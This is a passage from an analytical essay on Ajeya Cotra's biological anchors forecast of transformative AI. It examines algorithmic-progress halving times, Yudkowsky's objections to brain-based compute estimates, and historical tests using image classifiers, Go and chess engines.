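| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^31 | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 10^34 | 2047 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10^36 | 2053 |

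(The short-horizon figures don't quite agree. A fall from 10^31 to 3 × 10^29 is about thirtyfold, so either Cotra rounded one of the medians heavily or one of them is wrong.)

Yudkowsky's essay summarises these rates as a halving every two to three years, which is accurate for every anchor except the lifetime one. In general, the anchors that start higher fall faster and can fall further, probably because methods that need more computing have more waste to remove. The gap between the lowest and highest medians therefore shrinks from thirteen orders of magnitude in 2020 to ten in 2100.

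Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, which had set the standard in 2012. The most recent, EfficientNet, needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and across all six the compute needed halved every 16 months. The study also reported that the time software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

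Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Cotra didn't examine it in detail, because it predated the boom in neural networks and mostly covered fields other than machine learning. Paul Christiano, who knew its results, told her they were consistent with halving times between 13 and 36 months.

Cotra then chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggests. The studies cover narrow problems with clear scores that many researchers were trying to improve directly. Nobody can directly improve a transformative model until one exists, so progress has to come from methods developed for other tasks. A transformative model may also need separate advances in vision, language and movement, in which case halving the computing needed for one of them would not halve the total.

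These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they don't determine the size of the adjustment. Cotra says there is "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would adjust the other way. She had done very little research on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The adjustment turned out to make the forecast less accurate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the actual gain at about threefold a year, compared with about 1.3-fold in the report.

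The limits look harder to defend than the rates. A halving every 13 months for 21 years is a gain of several hundred thousandfold, more than Cotra allows any anchor over eighty years. Image classifiers gained 44-fold in seven years, nearly half of the hundredfold gain she allows the short-horizon anchor for the rest of the century. Her two reasons for caution would explain a slower pace, but not why progress should stop at a hundredfold. Some limit must exist, since every task takes some computation, but a limit this tight implies that the methods available around 2020 were already within a factor of a hundred of the best this century will produce.

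The evolution anchor raises a further difficulty because the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed for training. In the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, one commenter would not have been surprised if better simulation design saved six orders of magnitude of compute, one more than Cotra's limit. Another exchange there did not settle whether this anchor should fall faster or slower than the others. The anchor has a weight of only 10%, so it has little effect on the overall median.

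### A worked example

If h is the halving time in years, the requirement falls by a factor of 2^(t/h) after t years, until the reduction reaches its limit. The table applies this to a requirement of 10^34 FLOP in 2020, close to the median of Cotra's whole distribution. The limit in the last column is 1,000-fold, which she uses for the medium-horizon anchor.

| Halving time | Gain by 2040 | Requirement in 2040 | In 2060, no limit | In 2060, with limit |
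|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1,024-fold | 10^31 | 10^28 | 10^31 |
| 2.5 years | 256-fold | 4 × 10^31 | 1.5 × 10^29 | 10^31 |
| 3 years | 102-fold | 10^32 | 10^30 | 10^31 |

In 2040 the limit only reduces a gain of 1,024-fold to 1,000-fold. By 2060 every row has reached the limit, so the halving time makes no difference. Under the hundredfold limit for the short-horizon anchor, all three requirements would already have reached their minimum of 10^32 in 2040.

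If Cotra had used the 16-month rate for image classifiers without adjusting it, the requirement would have halved fifteen times by 2040 and fallen to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, about thirty times lower than the two-year rate gives. The thousandfold limit would remove most of that difference. Anyone who thinks the report underestimates algorithmic progress would therefore need to change both the halving time and the limit.

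Cotra enters each rate as a single value, although she treats the 2020 requirement as a wide distribution. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, as saying that this made the model overconfident. For example, if the halving time could be either 16 months or three years, the 2040 requirement could differ by a factor of more than 300, but the report's final distribution includes none of that uncertainty.

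### Where different kinds of progress enter the model

Small improvements to known methods fit the yearly discount well. A slightly better training procedure saves some compute, other teams adopt it, and over many years such savings accumulate at a roughly steady rate.

The starting distribution includes larger improvements that a team could have made within a few years of 2020. The weights on the anchors partly reflect how likely those improvements are, because the short- and medium-horizon anchors, which have half of the total weight, depend on shortcuts to quicker feedback.

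Researchers might instead find such a shortcut in 2035. The report gives each anchor only a halving time and a limit, with no separate allowance for horizons that shorten later. If the long-horizon anchor were right in 2020 and researchers then reduced the horizon to the medium range, the median requirement would drop from 10^38 to 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or more than 3,000-fold. The discount for the long-horizon anchor takes about 23 years to produce a gain that large. Reducing the horizon to the short range would cut the requirement ten-million-fold, which is more than the limit allows.

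So the discount can include a sudden advance only as part of an average. Kokotajlo expected ordinary improvements to halve the requirement less often than every two and a half years, with occasional breakthroughs making the overall pace faster. If he is right, a forecaster could get the average right and still be badly wrong about the requirement in most years. Suppose ordinary work halves the requirement every five years and one breakthrough in the sixteenth year reduces it a hundredfold. After twenty years the total gain is 1,600-fold, the same as a steady halving every 1.9 years. After fifteen years, though, the gain is only eightfold, whereas the steady rate would give about 250-fold.

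Cotra distinguishes incremental progress from breakthroughs, which she defines as advances that make a previously impossible or astronomically expensive task feasible. The halving times describe only incremental progress. A breakthrough would matter most in the case that receives her last 10%, but she calculates her dates as if transformative AI won't arrive this century in that case, so the chance of a breakthrough there adds nothing to her probabilities.

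### A method unlike training a brain-sized network

The form of the model doesn't exclude such a method. Cotra started from computation rather than parameters partly because one can compare computation across very different designs, from hand-written programs to pure machine learning. Any program uses some number of FLOP, so a machine built on an unfamiliar principle still falls somewhere on the distribution.

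The neural network anchors are more specific, because they assume that a model has about the same ratio of parameters to computation as existing networks. Cotra gives two examples of designs with different ratios. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue did an enormous amount of computing with relatively few learned values. GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each input. A transformative system similar to Deep Blue might need far less training data than the formula predicts, and many orders of magnitude less training compute.

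Cotra's distribution may still give some probability to a total that low, but that probability comes from anchors that describe other methods, mainly the lifetime anchor and the lower end of the short-horizon anchor. The calculation doesn't estimate how likely researchers are to find a route like Deep Blue's or how much computing it would take. For years after 2020, the model can represent such a discovery only as faster algorithmic progress.

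Samuel Dylan Martin, another commenter under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, thought this would defeat the purpose of the calculation. He wrote that one could add a factor for the savings from methods quite unlike today's, but nobody would know its value, so all the uncertainty would move into that factor. He added that the problem is less serious for people who expect the first transformative system to look at least somewhat like existing neural networks, because for them the unknown factor stays close to one.

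### Keeping the framework without the anchors

Kokotajlo proposed a way to use Cotra's framework without settling the disagreement about biology. He agreed that making everyone put all their probability on her six anchors would be misleading, since AGI might arise in many other ways, but he did not consider the anchors essential to the framework. When he used it, he replaced them with his own distribution over orders of magnitude of compute, informed by the anchors and other evidence. He kept the rest of the model and suggested that others could add to it, for example with a limit on available data or a chance of a paradigm change.

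Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, answered that this did not address Yudkowsky's main objection, which is that nobody knows how to predict how much computing AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. A forecaster who deletes the anchors and enters a distribution still needs a reason for choosing it. Shimi thought Yudkowsky might change his mind if someone offered real evidence about the computing required, but he saw none in the discussion. He also argued that anyone who knew how to turn computing into AGI would already know how to build it, and AGI would then be very close.

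Kokotajlo's proposal has some value even if Shimi is right. Under it, people state their assumptions in a common unit and work out what follows from them, so two forecasters can find out whether they disagree about the starting requirement or about the rate of progress. It can't improve a poorly founded starting distribution. Kokotajlo later recalled changing the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and getting a median date of about 2030 instead of her 2050. When a critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition had come first, he said he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He readily accepted that intuition still played a central part.

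Shimi's last argument goes too far, because people can have evidence about what a project will take before they know how to complete it. Cotra's study of how training compute grows with network size is an example. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is an attempt to supply such evidence without using biology. Its structure is much like Cotra's, with investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress as separate inputs, but it uses scaling laws, the measured relationships between a network's performance and its size and training data, to bound the compute a transformative model needs. That addresses part of what Shimi asked for. The model still relies on the behaviour of one family of methods, so Kokotajlo can't use it to decide how much probability to give to an approach that nobody has yet invented.

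## If AGI will not use computation as brains do, is the comparison worthless?

Yudkowsky thinks measurements of brains and of evolution have almost no bearing on what a machine needs, so changing the anchors or the halving times would not satisfy him. His argument is spread across the dialogues of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* and goes roughly as follows.

1. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing AGI requires at each level of knowledge.
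2. Forecasters can graph the available computing power. They have no good measure of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much computing AGI requires at any given level of it.
3. Ignorance of any one of these is enough to invalidate a prediction of the date.
4. Biology supplies a single data point, which is how much computing evolution needed to build a general intelligence by methods very unlike an engineer's.
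5. Two processes that use a resource in very different ways need not use similar amounts of it, so a figure for one cannot serve as a base rate for the other.
6. Biology therefore leaves the requirement unknown, and nobody should use a biological estimate as the median of a distribution, however wide.

Yudkowsky illustrates the part about ignorance with a joke law: the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose somebody calculates that the minimum is now 200, and that the cleverest people alive have an IQ of about 190. Under this law, somebody will be able to destroy the world in fifteen years. Even if the rate of decline were exactly right, that estimate would be worthless if nobody could know that the starting figure was 200. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec made this mistake. Moravec studied hardware growth carefully, then set the requirement at 10^13 operations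 per second with no evidence about what a machine would need.

Ignorance of one factor doesn't necessarily ruin the prediction, because the effect depends on how much that factor could vary. Yudkowsky allows that Moravec could have argued that human engineers are competent enough to need at most one or two orders of magnitude more computing than biology. If that were true, not knowing the exact figure would have shifted his date by only about seven years. Cotra doesn't need a separate measure of knowledge either. Her model uses the computing AGI would have required in 2020 and the rate at which that requirement falls, whatever mix of discoveries causes the fall.

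So the argument depends mainly on the claim that a biological figure can't help estimate how much computation AGI requires. Holden Karnofsky complained in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacks assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly avoids, but the claim about biological figures applies to any forecast that starts from biology.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky supports the claim with an analogy to power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will need 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. He says an argument from comparable computation has the same form, so if one were valid, the other would be too.

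People can see that the comparison is absurd for energy because they know that neurons burn food to pump ions across their membranes, while chips switch electric currents. They know much less about how brains use computation, and less still about how the first AGI will. Yudkowsky thinks this ignorance makes the comparison look better than it is. He expects that anyone who learned both mechanisms in detail would find them so different that the comparison was useless, and he thinks a person who can foresee changing their mind in this way should change it now.

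Yudkowsky has reasons for expecting the differences to be large. Neurons fire slowly, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain can do at the speed of perception takes no more than a hundred successive steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps in a row each second. A machine that is fast in sequence can imitate a parallel one by doing the jobs in turn, but the reverse is not generally possible, because some steps need the result of the step before. Yudkowsky imagines someone building a word processor on a computer that runs at only 100 steps a second. The computer might need a billion processors, and that number would not show how much computing word processing requires.

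This argument is convincing for word processors but less so for neural networks, which, like brains, work mostly in parallel. ResNet-152, the image classifier in Carlsmith's example, has 152 layers that run one after another, so it labels a picture in not many more steps than the rule of thumb allows for a brain. Yudkowsky would reply that the first AGI may not look like today's networks and may have a large component that isn't a neural network.

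Yudkowsky also argues that brains waste computation, and part of his evidence is that they waste energy. He estimates that the brain's computing is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. He adds that evolution has had much less time to refine the software for general intelligence than to refine neurons. One commenter disputed that biology is wasteful, noting that cells copy DNA with no more than about ten times the minimum energy physics requires. Another replied that this missed the point, because energy efficiency is not computational efficiency. That reply is right, but it also counts against Yudkowsky's figure. If he won't reason from a brain's watts to a machine's, he can't put much weight on those watts as evidence about the brain's algorithms. His point about how recently general intelligence evolved doesn't depend on energy, so the objection doesn't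 affect it.

The analogy is also weak because the 20-watt figure becomes more useful as we learn how brains and chips use energy. Matching Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s takes about ten V100 chips, which together draw far more than 20 watts. An engineer who knows how much energy a chip uses per FLOP can calculate how much more, and can revise the answer as chips improve. The difference in mechanism doesn't prevent the comparison, because we know the rate for converting one kind of consumption into the other. Nobody has measured the equivalent rate for computation, which is how many machine FLOP it takes to do the work of one brain FLOP, and this seems to me the real strength of Yudkowsky's objection.

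### What more computing buys

Computation also affects ability more directly than power does, because more power helps only by allowing more computation. A program performs just as well on a chip that does the same arithmetic with half the energy, but cutting the arithmetic a thousandfold while using the same energy makes the program perform worse or take a thousand times as long.

Scott Alexander, in his review *Biological Anchors*, tests this with an analogy. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. He takes the moon's size as his anchor because the moon travels through space. He puts its diameter at 220 miles, about a tenth of the true figure, and assumes that the length of the largest ship doubles every 18 years from the 200 metres of the *Great Eastern* in 1858. He gets a ship as big as the moon in 2052, which is also Cotra's median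 date for transformative AI. Alexander admits to fudging the numbers. The scientist has extrapolated ship size, which is easy to measure, but space travel requires a rocket, which he lacks.

Alexander then describes how computing might differ from the size of ships. Someone with no idea how to design a mind could rerun evolution until something intelligent came out. Someone who knew no Go strategy could search every possible sequence of moves, given vastly more computing than the world has. Enough computing can therefore make up for not knowing how to do something, and learning how amounts to finding a way that needs less computing. Alexander's Victorian replies that one could always stand a very long ship on its end and climb it into space. The point is that a trade-off may exist in principle but at such a bad rate that it never matters.

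Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, argued from history in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that added computing has produced progress in AI at a fairly good rate. The computing used for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, he wrote, while the human labour applied to AI and its supporting software has grown by only a few. He thinks that on any plausible division of the credit, growth in hardware explains more of the progress than growth in labour does. Cheaper computing also produces some of the improvement in software, because researchers can run more experiments and use methods that would have been useless on slower machines. He recommends that forecasters model computing, labour and time together, and give computing the most attention.

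Vanessa Kosoy objected that a field with the same hundred researchers every year still learns something every year, so algorithms can improve enormously over time even if the workforce grows slowly. She is right, so the two growth rates can't settle the matter alone. Shulman had other evidence in mind, including trials of old and new software on old and new hardware, the effects of graphics chips becoming available for general computing, and data on whether computing or labour better predicts the results in individual papers. He said this evidence tends to favour hardware, but he gave no figures in the comment.

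Paul Christiano compared the chess program Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. With the later software, a team could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less computing than the winner. With later hardware, it could have won for well over 1,000 times less money. By this measure, hardware mattered more. But Christiano added that software mattered more if the aim is to play at the standard of 2015, because the old software could hardly reach that standard on any amount of hardware.

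Mark Xu proposed that more computing improves each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which returns diminish steeply, and that new algorithms mainly extend this range. On this view, most improvement comes from more computing, but only because researchers keep finding ways to use more of it. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relationship between computing and performance should hold across very different algorithms, and Xu's account depends on that being roughly true.

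Shulman's case is good enough to show that computing is a better quantity to forecast with than power. Later events also support it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with being right about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing, though it no longer finds her date in the 2050s plausible. But all of this evidence compares machines with other machines. A forecaster can accept that ten times the computing makes a better program and still not know how much computing a program needs to equal a brain.

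### Putting a distribution on the conversion factor

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed treating the missing conversion rate between brains and machines as one more uncertain quantity. The rate changes over time, but a forecaster can have a probability distribution over it too. The commenter asked why, if one can estimate an unknown from several other unknowns, it isn't useful to know more about some of them.

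The proposal is that R = C × B, where R is the computing a machine requires, B is the computing the brain does, and C is the conversion factor. Cotra's central estimate of C for running a transformative model is 10. A better estimate of B helps less the more uncertain C is. Suppose the ranges for B and C each cover four orders of magnitude, as Carlsmith's range for B does. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the range for R covers about 5.7 orders of magnitude, the square root of 4² + 4². Learning B exactly would narrow this range substantially, to four orders of magnitude.

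Now suppose the range for C covers twenty orders of magnitude. (Charlie Steiner, another commenter, raised the possibility that advances in software could change the hardware AGI needs by more than that.) The range for R then covers 20.4 orders, and learning the brain's exact rate would narrow it only to twenty. Carlsmith's investigation, which is valuable in the first case, is therefore nearly irrelevant here. This example illustrates Samuel Dylan Martin's worry about moving all the uncertainty into one factor.

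Both calculations assume that a forecaster's beliefs about C don't depend on B, which Yudkowsky would reject. If neuroscientists found that the brain does ten times as much useful computing as anyone had thought, the commenter would leave C alone and raise R tenfold, while Yudkowsky would leave R alone and cut C to a tenth. We can't tell from the formula which of them is right, because C is defined as R divided by B.

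While explaining how the framework could work, Xu similarly conceded that an estimate of the 2020 requirement for AGI in FLOP might be badly wrong. He compared it to estimating the requirement in watts of 1950, with an allowance for later machines doing more with each watt. The arithmetic would be consistent, but the starting estimate could still be hopeless.

### How steady is the factor?

If C were similar across many tasks, that would be a reason to expect a similar value for general intelligence. But it is tiny for some tasks. Yudkowsky mentions how bad people are at adding numbers like 16,986 and 11,398 in their heads. If a person takes ten seconds to do this, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^16 FLOP in that time, while a chip needs one operation, so C is about 10^-16. This exaggerates the gap because most of the brain is busy with other things, but even if only a millionth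 of it worked on the sum, C would be 10^-10.

For vision, the factor C is much closer to one. Moravec estimated that a program needs 10^9 instructions per second to do what a retina does. If the retina does about a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computing, in line with its volume, Carlsmith's range for the whole brain implies between 10^8 and 10^12 FLOP/s for the retina. If an instruction counts as one FLOP, C is then between a thousandth and ten. C would be higher if the program leaves out some of what the retina does, which Carlsmith thought possible.

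The contrast suggests that C depends on how long evolution selected for ability at a task, and how strongly. Animals have needed good vision for hundreds of millions of years and have never needed to add five-digit numbers. General intelligence lies somewhere between. It is recent, which favours Yudkowsky's view that evolution implemented it wastefully. But it probably relies on much older abilities, such as perception, memory and the control of movement, at which the brain may be hard to beat. People who disagree about C may largely disagree about how much of general intelligence consists of these older abilities.

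Christiano's comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts, which Cotra used for the lifetime anchor, is another way to estimate C. If AI resembled those inventions, C would be uncertain by a few orders of magnitude and Carlsmith's work would be valuable. But the inventions look about a hundred times worse when the comparison uses manufacturing cost instead of energy. Alexander also doubts that such comparisons carry over, since cars have no leg muscles and aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Telescopes do form images the way the lens of an eye does, but he thinks they differ from eyes by too many orders of magnitude for a comparison to mean much.

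Another difficulty is that people can make such a comparison only after someone has built the invention. In 1900 nobody could have compared birds with powered aeroplanes, because no powered aeroplane had flown. A list of working inventions is therefore evidence about how inefficient a first AGI might be once people know how to build one. It is much weaker evidence that people in 2020 knew enough to build one, whether at ten times the brain's rate of computation or at any other rate.

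According to *Biological Anchors*, Cotra also compared AI systems with animals of similar computing capacity. Running AlphaStar takes about as much computing as a honeybee's brain does, and the two seemed to her about equally impressive. Alexander reasonably asks what they are supposed to be impressive at. The program can't forage and the bee can't play StarCraft, so they share no task on which to measure C. The comparison might be evidence against C being as high as a million, but it can hardly distinguish 1 from 100.

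Yudkowsky imagines Moravec arguing in 1988 that evolution is stupid, so once engineers have as much computing as a brain, working out how to configure it shouldn't be very hard. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of the day should have done better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a stronger example still, because the cheapest modern computer far exceeds Cotra's estimate of the computing done by its nervous system, yet nobody had simulated the worm convincingly by 2020.

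These examples refute the idea that adequate hardware soon leads to the corresponding ability. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the brain's computing is informative about a machine's. A simulated worm has to reproduce one animal's behaviour, which may be harder than matching what the animal can achieve, and a mechanical spider needs legs and sensors as well as a brain. Roboticists in 1988 also had no supercomputers to devote to spiders, and Moravec had always said that machines are useful to AI only once researchers have access to them. The failures do show that C can be very large while people lack the relevant knowledge, and the arithmetic example shows that it can be tiny once they have it.

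Chess gives the clearest evidence that C may not be a single number. Fritz and Stockfish are programs that play the same game on the same kind of machine, yet the rate of exchange between them is about 50 at the 1995 standard of play and far higher at the 2015 standard. The rate could easily vary as much between a brain and a machine, depending on which abilities the machine has to match.

### No information, or too little?

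The comparison seems to carry at least some information, because brains and machines have to solve some of the same problems, and a problem that inherently takes a lot of computation will take a lot in both. If neuroscientists found that a brain does 10^25 useful FLOP per second, it would be reasonable to think general intelligence takes somewhat more computation than previously thought, since the only known example of it would have turned out to use a great deal. Even the brain's power use of 20 watts is slightly informative, since someone who had no idea whether thinking takes a milliwatt or a gigawatt would learn something from it.

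Humbali, a muddled defender of base rates in Yudkowsky's essay, makes a weak claim of this kind. He suggests that AGI was unlikely to appear when the best supercomputers could do only ten million operations per second, and that it would be surprising if it had still not appeared when they could do ten quintillion. These limits are six orders of magnitude below and above Moravec's 10^13. Yudkowsky replies that such a wide range makes a correct prediction more likely and less impressive. He is objecting to how little Humbali claims, which leaves open whether the claim is true.

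Christiano thought that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should name the method they are comparing it with. He also thought past forecasts resembling biological anchors had done relatively well against the alternatives. Oliver Habryka answered that good forecasters often can't spell out their methods, and that a criticism can be sound even if the critic offers no replacement. Yudkowsky accepts that anyone who makes plans is implicitly using probabilities, but says these will be intuitive and not very good, and that a wise forecaster admits this. But an intuition about how much computing AGI needs must be based on something, and he doesn't explain why it should ignore the human brain, the only general intelligence anyone has been able to examine.

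His objection to using the estimate as a median is much stronger. Setting the median at ten times the brain's rate requires a reason to think that C is as likely to be above 10 as below it. The evidence on C comes from dissimilar tasks, depends on the choice of measure, and ranges from far below 1 to far above it. A requirement that falls as knowledge grows also equals ten times the brain's rate at only one moment, if ever, and nothing in biology suggests that this moment was around 2020. Cotra based her median on her judgements of how human designs compare with evolved ones and how the AI of 2020 compared with animals, so a reader who distrusts those judgements can't get the same median from the brain estimate alone.

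## Is algorithmic progress a steady discount or a change of method?

In Cotra's model, researchers gradually find ways to train the same enormous neural network with less computing. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will ever do that training. He writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the developers of AGI will take "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way". The training run he has in mind is ten trillion rounds of gradient descent on a model with 300 trillion parameters, close to what Cotra's short-horizon anchor requires. If he is right, nobody will pay for that run in 2040, however far its cost has fallen.

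People who hold these two views could agree about how fast the computing requirement has fallen so far but would still disagree about whether that rate predicts the next fall. Small improvements to one method may well continue at a similar pace. A new method could cut the requirement by a factor of three or a factor of a million, and the old method's history gives little indication which.

### Why estimates from the best-known method come out too high

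Yudkowsky's argument starts from the fact that knowledge of how to build AI is seldom lost. A forecaster can estimate the computing required by whichever known method needs the least. If people later find a method that needs less, they will use it; otherwise they can keep using the old one. An estimate based on today's method is therefore likely to be too high for any later date, even though nobody can say what will replace that method.

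His example is the estimate of 10^43 operations for evolution, which he says he dismissed as absurdly large when he saw it in about 2006. He had not foreseen that researchers would train networks by gradient descent, and he thinks only a handful of leading specialists could have. He reasoned that rerunning evolution appealed to people mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind. A method chosen for that reason is likely to be wasteful, and people who learn even a little about minds should be able to improve on it.

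Yudkowsky also argues from economics that researchers look for the cheapest and quickest route to their next result, so they won't keep to the route a forecaster has costed if they see a better one. In 2021 he gave mixture of experts as an example, describing it as a way to train smaller networks in pieces and combine them. He did not expect it to lead anywhere, and said he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had, because he doesn't want AGI to arrive sooner. The technique has since become common in large language models. He would count it as a change within deep learning, but he thought even a change of that size would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut costs much faster than by half every two years.

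People may use more computing even after a new method reduces the amount needed for a given result, as has recently happened in AI. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a program that predicted film ratings better than its own. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the outputs of 107 models of about half a dozen types. Training one much larger model would have been simpler, but at the time wider networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work, so nobody had a standard way to get better results from much more computing. Deep learning provided one, and researchers then used far more computing than before. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument if the argument is applied only to a fixed level of performance, because the computing needed to match the 2007 result could fall even as researchers chose to use more.

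Yudkowsky raises the best objection himself, in an imagined reply from Open Philanthropy. If compute estimates based on known methods are always too high, he should have told Moravec in 1988 to expect AGI sooner than 2010, and that would have been wrong. Yudkowsky gives the objection some weight. As a teenager he did reason that way, and had "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on a T-shirt. He answers that Moravec's figure was probably more than a human-level mind needs in principle, but was useless for predicting when AGI would arrive because it left out how quickly people would learn to build one.

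Given that answer, the knowledge argument implies that the compute required for AGI will fall, but not by how much. Cotra's model already assumes that every anchor falls each year. To show that she is wrong, Yudkowsky needs evidence that the falls are larger than she assumes, or too irregular to describe with a yearly rate.

### From evolution's cost towards one brain's

For readers who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests that as people learn, the computing required for AGI falls from the amount evolution used to produce brains towards the amount one brain uses. In about 1960, he supposes, researchers with unlimited computing could have got AGI quickly only by running a vast evolutionary tournament among programs, which would have taken 10^43 operations. By 2020 they knew about gradient descent, and the requirement had fallen by about ten orders of magnitude. He expects it to keep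 falling.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the biological anchors framework already does this. Cotra puts a lifetime anchor near one end of Yudkowsky's range and an evolution anchor at the other, places most of the probability between them, and moves the whole distribution down over time.

The two pictures also imply a similar average pace. Ten orders of magnitude in sixty years is a halving about every 1.8 years, and Cotra assumes a halving time of two years for half of her anchors. Yudkowsky picked round numbers to illustrate a point, so the match isn't evidence that either is right. But it shows that someone can accept his picture of the past without thinking Cotra's yearly rates are far too slow.

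Yudkowsky and Cotra differ more about how far the requirement can fall. If the lower end of Yudkowsky's range is the 10^24 FLOP of a brain's first 32 years, then a requirement of 10^33 FLOP in 2020 could still fall by nine orders of magnitude. Cotra allows a fall of three orders of magnitude for the medium-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor. In her model, each anchor's requirement falls only to its own limit. The evolution anchor still requires 10^36 FLOP at the end of the century, and no discovery can turn it into something like the lifetime anchor. Kokotajlo is right that her distribution covers the same range, but her model largely leaves out the movement from one kind of method to another, which is the main feature of Yudkowsky's picture.

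Yudkowsky calls the two-anchor picture just a clever argument, meant to help people who will make the mistake anyway to make it slightly less badly. He advises against estimating dates from the movement between the anchors. To consider how far progress could go, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Such a machine ran at around a hundred million steps a second, so if the textbook could exist, AI could require less computing than a single brain does.

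### Testing the discount on the past

Yudkowsky tests the yearly discount by applying it in reverse. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a result every two or three years, then old methods should be able to produce a recent result with enough extra computing. The table shows how much extra computing that would take.

| Halving time | 2006 methods, 2021 results (15 years) | 2006 methods, AlphaGo (about 10 years) | 2017 methods, GPT-2 (2 years) |
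|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 181-fold | 32-fold | 2-fold |
| 2.5 years | 64-fold | 16-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3 years | 32-fold | 10-fold | 1.6-fold |

Yudkowsky's own figures are around 50-fold for the results of 2021, 8- to 16-fold for professional-level Go and about twofold for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He finds these hard to believe. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were just beginning to publish a way to train networks of several layers, by training one layer at a time and then joining them, and even that failed with too many layers. He also asks whether researchers could have matched GPT-2 with the kinds of network in use before 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared.

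In the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy insists that its model fits the past very well, but Yudkowsky leaves its explanation blank because he can't predict what it would be. Cotra replied in the comments that she thought a good team could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computing, and AlphaGo-level performance several years earlier with significantly more. She wasn't sure of the exact ratios.

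Cotra's definition of a year's requirement makes the test easier to pass than Yudkowsky's does, because he fixes knowledge at the starting date while she gives the team two to five years of research. A team that began in 2017 would have until at least 2019, when GPT-2 came out anyway, so this case is almost no test under her definition. The Go case is harder, because a team that began in 2006 would have had until some time between 2008 and 2011 to work out most of what made AlphaGo possible. Cotra's "several years" doesn't clearly reach back that far, so she left the more difficult half of the challenge unanswered.

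Another commenter expected her to say that the halving time is an average over many tasks, some of which progress much faster. That is a fair defence of the rate, but it weakens the forecast, because a transformative model has to do a particular set of tasks, and nobody knows whether progress on those will be fast or slow.

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an essay that combines trends in computing and algorithms, reports measurements for two cases close to Yudkowsky's. They come from the same OpenAI work that Cotra used for image classifiers. Transformers surpassed seq2seq, an earlier kind of model, at English-to-French translation after three years, with 61 times less training compute. At Cotra's rates, the saving would have been between two- and threefold. AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, one year later with an eighth of the compute. Her rates would give a saving of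 less than a third over that year.

These figures support Yudkowsky's suspicion that the discount is too small for some of the advances that mattered most. They also count somewhat against his stronger claim, because a conversion rate between old and new computing did exist: the old translation method needed 61 times as much computing, but it could still do the task. Both figures come from striking cases, and typical progress may have been slower.

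Readers even disagreed about whether halving the computing needed every 2.5 years was too fast or too slow. Adam Shimi took Yudkowsky to mean that it is too fast for most periods, with the gains concentrated just after a new method appears. Kokotajlo thought it too slow on average, because of occasional breakthroughs. The arithmetic for Go favours Kokotajlo. Halving every 2.5 years gives a 16-fold reduction in ten years, so if methods from 2006 would have needed more than 16 times the computing to play like AlphaGo, the computing needed to play at that level fell faster than the assumed rate. Shimi could still be right that progress was slower than this in most individual years.

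### Old and new chess programs

Chess allows a more direct test because programs from different decades can run on the same machine, and Elo ratings provide a standard measure of their strength. Hippke, a LessWrong contributor, ran several such tests. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Stockfish on a 1994 personal computer plays as well as Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish 8 is rated about 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 when limited to the computing power of a 1997 home computer. Hippke estimates that the improvement in software is equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times more computing power.

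Hippke then tested an old program at Paul Christiano's request, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Christiano used the results to compare Fritz with the newer Stockfish. Stockfish needed about a fiftieth of the computing that Fritz did to play at the 1995 standard, and Fritz could hardly reach the 2015 standard on any machine. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 over later versions, which judge positions with a trained neural network, because he wanted to compare only the computing that programs use while playing. His figures therefore describe inference, while Cotra's discount applies to training.

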